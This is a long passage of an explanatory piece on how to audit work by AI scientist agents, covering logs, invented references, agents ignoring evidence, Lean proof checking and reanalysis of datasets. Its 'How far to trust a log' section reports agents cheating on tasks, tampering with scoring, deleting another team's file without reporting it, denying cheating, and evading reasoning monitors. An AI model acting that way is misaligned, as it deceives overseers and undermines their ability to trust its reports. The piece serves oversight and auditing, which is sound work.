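Later accounts of the study are less careful than the paper. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published in December 2025, Kasirzadeh said that the team had seen AI scientists peek at test data, and the written summary adds that the systems "cherry-pick easier benchmarks". The paper states that neither system peeked, and that only The AI Scientist favoured easier datasets. The talk was very short, and "peeking" may have been loose shorthand for the selection mechanisms, which did have access to test scores. Still, someone relying on the talk would think that both systems had trained on test data. Claims are worth tracing to the original paper even when one of its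 own authors repeats them.

Both systems are also old and used models from 2025 or earlier. The rates are weak evidence about a current AI scientist, but an auditor can check one for the same faults.

### How much the files help an auditor

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model could detect whether a project had each of these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When a fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they planted it, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data.

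It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy on leakage rose from 46% to 80%. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for papers by AI scientists.

Even with all the files, the auditing model missed 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If half the projects in a set had a particular fault, about 24% of those the model passed would have it. The model also had an easier task than a real auditor, because its instructions named the fault to look for. A newer model or a patient person would probably do better, but these figures are a reason to treat a clean automated audit as moderate evidence.

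The auditor reads the paper and the code side by side to check whether the sample size, exclusions, comparison method and measure of success match. Few reviewers do this, although the editor of one agent-run journal did read the code.

To count discarded attempts, the auditor lists every analysis in the log and marks which ones the paper mentions. Failed scripts, abandoned branches and unused result files all count as attempts. The log of a single run doesn't include other runs that somebody started and discarded, so the auditor also has to ask the developer for a list of runs. The auditor can check that list against the bill for computing time, which also covers abandoned runs. Fujimura made this easy by reporting all five consecutive runs.

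### Checking the references

The last step of the audit is quick to start, because anyone can search for a cited title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Some references were impossible to find even before language models became common, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the rate of unfindable references had risen above that earlier level.

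They estimate that 2025 papers in these collections would contain 146,932 invented references if the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and found that 85% of the invented references were still there.

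The method can't show whether any particular reference is invented. It also checks only whether the title exists, so a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it would pass. Such citations are often a more serious problem for an auditor, who should therefore read the references the argument depends on. For instance, if the paper claims to contradict a consensus, the auditor should read the sources it cites for what the consensus is.

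For the rest of the references, a random sample is usually enough. If 10% of them are invented, a sample of 20 will include at least one invented reference about 88% of the time. An invented reference shows that nobody opened that source before the paper came out. It doesn't refute the finding, but it makes it more likely that other things went unchecked too.

### Whether the agent used its own evidence

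A reader can also use the log to check whether the AI scientist's conclusion follows from what it found. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for changes. In another, it controlled a real atomic force microscope.

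They used three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. To analyse the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the logs, for example as a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a change of belief, and mark how the steps were connected. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts the sample at 619 logs. On 25 of the logs, human experts agreed with the model's labels 96% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

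| What the logs contained | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent gathered and then ignored | 68% |
| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% |
| No change of belief at any point | 71% |
| A belief revised because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The agents ignored some evidence in 82% of routine tasks, such as setting up a simulation, where evidence mattered least. They did so in 60% of tasks that required testing hypotheses, which is still high for work like identifying an unknown substance. Changing the software used to run the model made little difference.

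A log counts toward the table's 68% if the agent ignored even one result, and an agent may reasonably ignore an uninformative result. The 26% is a share of all logs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's belief, so agents did not necessarily reject contrary evidence in the other 74%. Ríos-García and colleagues also did not label the notes of human chemists, who surely ignore some results too. According to Science News, it remains to be seen how models trained specifically to reason would do.

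An auditor can apply the same idea to a single paper by listing every test result in the log and checking what the agent did with each one. The first draft of the wetlands study would have failed this check because of its control tests.

An agent's answer may not have come from the data, even if its log is full of sensible analysis. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, along with the data needed to answer them. Agents built on Claude answered 95% correctly. They still answered 83% correctly without the data, because they already knew the biology or could rule out the other options.

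Zhang and Li then edited the data. In one version they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in another they reversed it so that it favoured a different answer. They gave an agent credit only if it was right on the original data, changed its answer or raised a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched to the newly favoured answer when the evidence was reversed. By this standard, accuracy fell to 41%. In one run the agent looked for the gene *PECAM1*, noted that the dataset did not contain it, and gave *PECAM1* as the answer anyway.

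They argue that an auditor can't tell from the logs whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents can take exactly the same steps on the original data and leave identical logs, even if only one of them would change its answer when the data changed. An auditor who has access to the AI scientist can test this by rerunning it on altered data. Hiding gene names also makes agents more likely to follow the data. On ten questions about genes, agents followed reversed evidence 58% of the time when they could see the names and 93% when they couldn't.

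Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem because the agents had to pick an answer, and a scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-known biology. The result is partly reassuring for findings that contradict the consensus. An agent that relies on memory will usually repeat what specialists already believe, so memory is a less likely explanation when an agent reports the opposite. A bug or a bad dataset could still explain the finding.

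### How far to trust a log

The most reliable part of a log is the list of commands and outputs, if separate software recorded it and the agent could not edit it. The agent's explanations of what it was doing are less reliable because the model wrote them.

How much suspicion is reasonable depends partly on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

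Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These rates come from scenarios designed to reveal cheating, so they don't predict how often a research result is fraudulent. But an auditor has good reason to check the work more closely if Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the experiments.

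Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published results for five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Common methods included searching the internet for a ready-made solution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. Reading their written reasoning didn't catch every case either, and the institute regards its rates as lower bounds.

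An AI system could find a result online and present it as its own discovery. The US standards agency NIST reviewed logs and found that some agents had solved test problems using outside information they were not supposed to have. An auditor can look for this by checking every web search and download that came before the result.

So far, agents seem to have been bad at hiding what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be on the list.

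Written reasoning may not stay a reliable record either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning, mostly in tests where it was instructed to. It saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Suspicious reasoning in a log is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a log without any is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

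A log can also be an accurate record of poor work, which is mainly a reason to distrust negative results. If an AI scientist reports that a method failed, the log may show real attempts that were never likely to succeed. Poor work can also affect a positive finding, because an agent that checks its own result poorly will report that it found no flaws.

### What a clean audit establishes

If the code runs, the numbers match, the method is the one described and the log lists every attempt, then the AI scientist did the work it reported. These checks rule out invented datasets and hidden attempts about as far as the log can be trusted, but they don't show that the claim is true.

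In the earlier example with a 1% starting probability, a positive finding has about a 5% probability of being true if bugs and selective reporting turn 10% of negative results positive. If the finding then passes an audit that, like Luo and colleagues' auditing model, misses 22% of such faults and wrongly flags 30% of sound results, the probability rises to about 9%. A perfect audit would raise it only to 14%, because false positives that arise by chance leave no trace in the code or the log.

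The data can also be wrong before the AI scientist receives them. If a laboratory mixed up two samples, every script will run correctly on the mislabelled files. And researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement, as may have happened with the gene *yciO*.

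## Checking mathematical results with proof software

In mathematics, software can check the argument itself, which goes further than auditing the records. The AI scientist's behavior then hardly matters, because a valid proof stays valid even if the agent ignored half of its notes. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the checking program, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search".

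### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first need to define "even", for example as equal to 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*. Then they state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. Finally they give the proof. Since *a* is 2 × *j* and *b* is 2 × *k*, the sum is 2 × (*j* + *k*), which fits the definition.

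People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. Lean expands these into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. Only the kernel has to be correct, because a badly written command may fail to produce a proof but can't make a correct kernel accept a wrong one.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof group objects by some relation and treat related objects as the same. A file can declare more axioms, including the very theorem it is supposed to prove, which makes the proof a single line. People can also write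 "sorry" in place of an unfinished step. Both problems are easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and unfinished steps show up in that list.

Most formal proofs build on mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Until recently, people had to translate each new proof into formal language by hand. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

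### What people still have to check

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, lists four questions to ask when someone announces a proof with these words. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* later applied all four to 26 Lean files behind that website's pages.

1. Does the Lean statement match what the announcement claims?
2. Does the code compile?
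3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

A computer can answer the last three questions, but it takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean to answer the first, which is about statement fidelity.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The twin prime conjecture is that there are arbitrarily large primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI scientist announces a proof, and its Lean file contains this statement:

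`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) → n < p`

In words, for every number *n* there is a number *p* such that, if *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime, then *p* is larger than *n*. Although this resembles the twin prime conjecture, it can be proved by choosing *p* = 4 every time. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" part is false, and logic counts an "if … then" statement with a false first part as true. The proof takes a line or two, uses no suspicious axioms and is accepted by the kernel, but it establishes nothing about twin primes. Stating the real conjecture requires replacing the arrow with an "and".

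A finished proof protects readers against a formal statement that is accidentally false, but not against one that is accidentally easier to prove than intended. For example, the Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it and people soon notice the mistake.

Sometimes the statement alone is very long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the most unusual groups. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That makes sense here,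 because a mistake in one group's definition would probably have made the whole list wrong.

In OpenAI's October release, the problem was usually much simpler. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had released the code to go with the papers and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

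Artificial Wasteland reports a similar problem with its own site. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, so it helps to record which version a proof was written for. In both collections, the proofs were much more reliable than the descriptions of them.

Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, reduces how much a person has to read. Someone writes the theorem statement in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and the AI's proof goes in another file. The tool then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only those axioms. A specialist can read a short statement in a few minutes and doesn't have to read the proof, even if it runs to a million lines.

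### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted a belief that much of theoretical computer science relied on. The belief concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The task is to find out whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2*ⁿ* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work.

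Researchers knew faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with all of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that this growth is unavoidable. Specifically, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, where *n* is the number of switches. If *c* were 0.1, every ten additional switches would double this minimum.

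The consensus in favor of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was weak, since it rested mainly on nobody having found a faster algorithm. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger version of it.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm. Apart from a factor that hardly matters, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

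*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because its top grows much more slowly than its bottom. Doubling the work therefore takes more and more extra switches. For any positive *c*, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2 to the power *cn* steps, and ETH rules out such an algorithm.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly longer running time, in which log log *n* is squared. The table shows the fraction in both versions, with the unknown constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2.

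| Number of switches | Fraction in the paper | Fraction in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| A number with about 20,000 digits | 6.3% | 100% |
| About 316,000 digits | 2.0% | 39% |
| About 323 million digits | 0.09% | 2.7% |
| About 331 billion digits | 0.004% | 0.15% |

The Lean version is worse at every size, but it also shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. Refuting ETH doesn't require this to happen at any particular rate, so the weaker theorem is enough, although it doesn't establish the exact speed claimed in the paper.

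The table also shows why nobody will use this algorithm to solve a real puzzle. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's version is faster than trying every setting only when a puzzle has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The refutation also leaves P versus NP open, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Results that relied on ETH have lost that support, but many of them may still be true.

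### From the AI's proof to a readable one

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found their algorithms on October 16. Anthropic reports that its model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens (word fragments).

Before publishing, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding and presenting the result. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the result refuted. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese science news report, quotes Impagliazzo calling the first version "completely unreadable". A team spent ten days on a clearer one.

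OpenAI released the rewritten paper and the Lean proof on October 26, and Anthropic released its own refutation later that day. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up some speed to make it easier to follow. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi are still studying the result and have said that their involvement doesn't certify the claim. They want a fully readable proof, an online meeting before the end of 2026 and possibly a conference in 2027.

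The case also shows that much checking can remain after a kernel has accepted a proof. Anthropic warns in its documentation that no machine checks whether the statements in the Lean file match those in the paper. Anthropic had other copies of its models make that comparison, and at the time of publication it knew of no person who had done so. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

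The second mismatch was that the Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. Computer scientists usually treat this difference as routine, but routine facts about running time can be hard to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a well-known proof that needs a computer to combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. He found this so obvious that he left it out when he wrote up the proof in 2025, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported on November 6 that he had closed the gap for the ETH proofs with the help of Claude agents, though a few of the connecting steps are still in ordinary prose.

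None of this leaves much doubt that ETH is false. A reader only needs the Lean statement to match ETH's definition, which is short and well known, and doesn't need the Lean file to match every detail of a long paper. The simpler proofs also help, because people can follow them on paper without relying on anyone's Lean definitions. The false SAT theorem had been through none of these checks when a journal published it.

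### Rebuilding a proof with a second checker

Like any software, a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof, which he had produced with AI help, was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows.

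Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, some parts could disappear before it checked them, so a proof could include nonsense in those parts without the kernel detecting it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The fake proof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but a week-old version had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author copied that part of the design. An AI specialised in cybersecurity later found several more errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

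Since then, people have written many more checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 in a public collection. He also built one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and people used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to, but an agent that can't find a proof has an incentive to look for a bug instead.

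An independent rebuild checks more than the kernel does. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 &amp; element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes one for a result OpenAI posted on November 24 about how fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers. The auditors recompiled OpenAI's 592 Lean files against a fixed version of mathlib, without running any of OpenAI's build scripts. Lean's own checker and nanoda both accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems, and the proof used only the three standard axioms.

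The same paper implies that circuits that test whether all the numbers in a list are different must be larger than researchers had been able to prove before. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only a special kind of network, and the step to ordinary circuits was in prose. The auditors proved that step in Lean. They also built a circuit that performs this test, which showed that such a circuit can exist under the formal definitions. If none could, "every circuit that performs this test is large" would be true for the same empty reason as the twin prime statement with *p* = 4.

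Not everyone has a computer that can rebuild a large proof. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will depend on somebody else's rebuild, so it matters who did it and whether they used up-to-date checkers.

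### When the formal and written proofs differ

Even if the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful Lean check therefore doesn't verify the paper itself.

In one small example, a chatbot received a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a request to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The chatbot corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) without saying so and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean accepted the chatbot's proof, but the user's argument was still wrong.

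Bastounis and colleagues then compare the paper and Lean code for OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. One intermediate result in the paper limits how rough a certain function can be. It controls the function's first *m* derivatives using information about *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs information about *m* + 5. Another estimate differs between the paper and the code in both form and proof.

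They also give a theoretical reason to expect such mismatches. No program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, and they show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is even harder. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

Most of this criticism is fair, but it is limited in scope. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim to have found an error in OpenAI's written proof. If a later step works with *m* + 5 derivatives, the paper's claim of *m* + 4 doesn't affect the final theorem. The difference does matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate elsewhere, because nothing in Lean supports the stronger version.

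The impossibility result rules out a method that would work for every text, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to compare with its formal proof. For example, a chatbot took less than four minutes to identify the mismatch in derivatives after being pointed to the right passage.

In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch cites their argument and responds that Lean has a good record, but this is uncharted territory. He expects people to read the proofs, fix them where necessary and get better at expressing theorems in Lean, all of which will take time. He mainly worries that Lean might verify a different theorem from the intended one. That would be more serious than verifying a different proof of the intended theorem, because the announced result would lack support.

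### Counterexamples and written proofs

Some results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge presented in July, don't need Lean. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes this map by turning (*u*, *v*) back into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero can be undone by another polynomial map.

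A single map can refute this if it has a constant, non-zero determinant and gives the same output for two different inputs. No map can undo it, since that would mean sending one output back to both inputs. A reader can calculate the determinant and insert the two inputs with ordinary algebra software. The claim is also so short that what someone checked is very unlikely to differ from what someone announced. Terence Tao noted in July that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

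Long written proofs are at the other extreme. In Fortune's (2026) coverage of the counterexample, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. AI systems made that judgment out of date within months, but the risk of filler is still a good reason to be careful with a proof that exists only in prose.

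The First Proof experiment of February 2026 illustrated how hard such proofs are to judge. Mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, so a model could not look them up. OpenAI published its attempts and at first thought six were probably right, but after outside experts commented, it accepted that one of the six was wrong. Most of the experts consulted about Google DeepMind's system Aletheia judged that it got six right, but they did not all agree about one of its answers. The two systems solved partly different sets of questions.

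Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can prove now. The difficulty of judging the answers has changed less. The ten proofs were fairly short, the correct answers were available within days, and many specialists were following closely, but OpenAI still misjudged one proof and experts disagreed about another. A paper on a question that nobody has answered before has none of these advantages. Experts can also take much longer to find a mistake. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks had been public for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis, which Babai then repaired.

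If an AI scientist offers only a written proof of an important result, it is therefore reasonable to ask for a Lean version before asking specialists to spend months reading. The developer can now often have an AI produce one. In a research roundup that covered First Proof, Anthropic (2026) suggested that tests of AI will have to move from solving problems to choosing which problems to solve. Proof software can't help with that choice, because its kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important.

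### Whether a proof that nobody understands settles the question

In 2026, Tao proposed a strict rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear and correct expert-level talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. In his view, a proof that no person can explain is incomplete, even if software has verified it. According to OpenAI's summary of an event that year, he also discussed the danger of relying on AI output without understanding or validating it.

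One objection is that chess players accept the best programs' moves as good even when grandmasters can't fully explain them. If that trust is reasonable, people have more reason to trust an unexplained theorem that several kernels have checked, because a chess program's evaluation is normally an estimate and a formal proof is not.

As with the Riemann hypothesis, a formal proof that passes the kernel's check shows that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is faithful to it, but doesn't explain why. Someone who wants to know only whether 3-SAT has an algorithm that runs faster than 2^(*cn*) for every constant *c* > 0 doesn't need to understand the algorithm. But mathematicians also want to know which methods a proof suggests and where else those methods might work. One interviewee told Fortune that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so that you could recreate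 the result from the idea.

Henry Yuen works on quantum parallel repetition, and OpenAI's October release included a result on that topic. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the interesting ideas were buried in Section 4 without any announcement, which would normally have made him suspect that the authors were hiding something. The Lean proof removed that worry, but he adds that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

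Understanding a result also helps in checking whether it is true. Anyone explaining the faulty twin prime proof in a talk would have to say "now take *p* to be 4", and the audience would notice. Tao's rule would therefore catch some misstatements that no kernel can. It would help most with theorems that have thousands of lines of new definitions, and least with a counterexample that fits on a page.

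The rule looks less attractive as a condition for releasing a result at all. Releasing the refutation of ETH let O'Donnell and Kintali write simpler proofs within two days, which they could hardly have done if OpenAI and Anthropic had waited until somebody could give the talk. But early release can leave other people with the tedious part of the work. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it. As a compromise with Tao's rule, a developer could publish the formal proof at once, label it as unexplained, and pay for the explanation. OpenAI has promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme that helps mathematicians do this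 kind of work.

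## Reanalysing the data the AI used

Outside mathematics, AI scientists often base their claims on searches of existing datasets. An audit can check whether a system ran the analysis it reported, but not whether another reasonable analysis of the same data would have given a different answer.

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that repeated attempts help an agent much more when it writes software than when it analyses data. A coding agent tests each version of a program and discards those that fail, which narrows the set of candidates. An agent analysing a dataset can change which people it includes, which variables it adjusts for and which statistical test it uses. Nearly every combination runs without an error and produces a number, so further attempts add possible explanations of the data. The contrast is not absolute, because tests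 miss some bugs and some analyses are plainly wrong, but it explains why working code is much weaker evidence of a correct result in data analysis than in software.

The problem is older than language models. In Science News' *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI’s scientific discoveries* (2019), Genevera Allen, then at Rice University, points out that software for sorting data into groups will find three groups if asked for three and four if asked for four.

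### Two agents and one health survey

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a large US health survey. The data included blood levels of vitamin D and answers to a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They told Agent A to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and Agent B to find no association. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend.

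| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | Survey weights; adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass, smoking and season | No survey weights; adjustment for little more than age and sex; a restricted sample |
| Reported change in depression score | −0.045 points per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.0050 to +0.0060 |
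| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

The two agents' conclusions conflict, but their estimates are largely compatible once expressed in the same units. Per 10 nmol/L, Agent B's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes Agent A's estimate of −0.045. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. By Agent A's estimate, even a difference of 100 nmol/L would correspond to less than half a point on the 27-point scale.

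The demonstration used one run per agent on one dataset, so it can't show how often agents reach opposite conclusions. The instructions also named most of the choices that separate the two analyses, so we learn little about whether an agent would find them by itself. But it shows that two readers could be given opposite main findings from the same data file, and that rerunning the code wouldn't reveal a problem with either one.

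Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a much larger version, with 4,946 runs by four language models on three datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied the instructions. Some instructions were neutral, some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and some asked the agent to look for support. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. Calling the hypothesis plausible made little difference on its own.

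A separate AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions pushed hardest for confirmation and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with code and data. A reader who obtains the prompt should look for any request to find evidence in favour of the claim.

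Separate teams of people can produce the same problem without anyone asking for a particular answer. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a significant association with depression. A single team testing 28 associations would normally have corrected for the number of tests. When Suchak and colleagues did so, only 13 remained significant, and the p-value for vitamin D rose from 0.032 to 0.153. They acknowledge that the right number of tests is debatable. Counting unpublished analyses that found no association would make the correction stricter still.

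### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a reanalyst runs all the defensible analyses instead of arguing about which one is right. Each decision with several reasonable options is a fork, and one complete set of choices is a specification. With three ways to select the sample, two definitions of the outcome, four sets of control variables and two rules for outliers, there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 specifications.

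The hard part is deciding which specifications are defensible, because enough bad ones can hide a good result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divide the work among agents that don't check their own output. One agent lists the points where the analysis could go more than one way. A second removes invalid options and chooses the significance test before any estimates exist. A third runs the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks the code for mistakes.

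Gao and Xiao applied this to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in total. The median cost was $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. They could reproduce the original estimates of all ten papers, so a simple rerun would have raised no alarm. These four papers show how differently the spread of results can look:

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Specifications that were also significant | What the reanalysis found |
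|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half as large |
| C | 95% | 3% | The authors had overstated their certainty |
| E | 22% | 0% | The result came from a poor comparison group |
| J | 93% | 47% | The "effect" appeared before its supposed cause |

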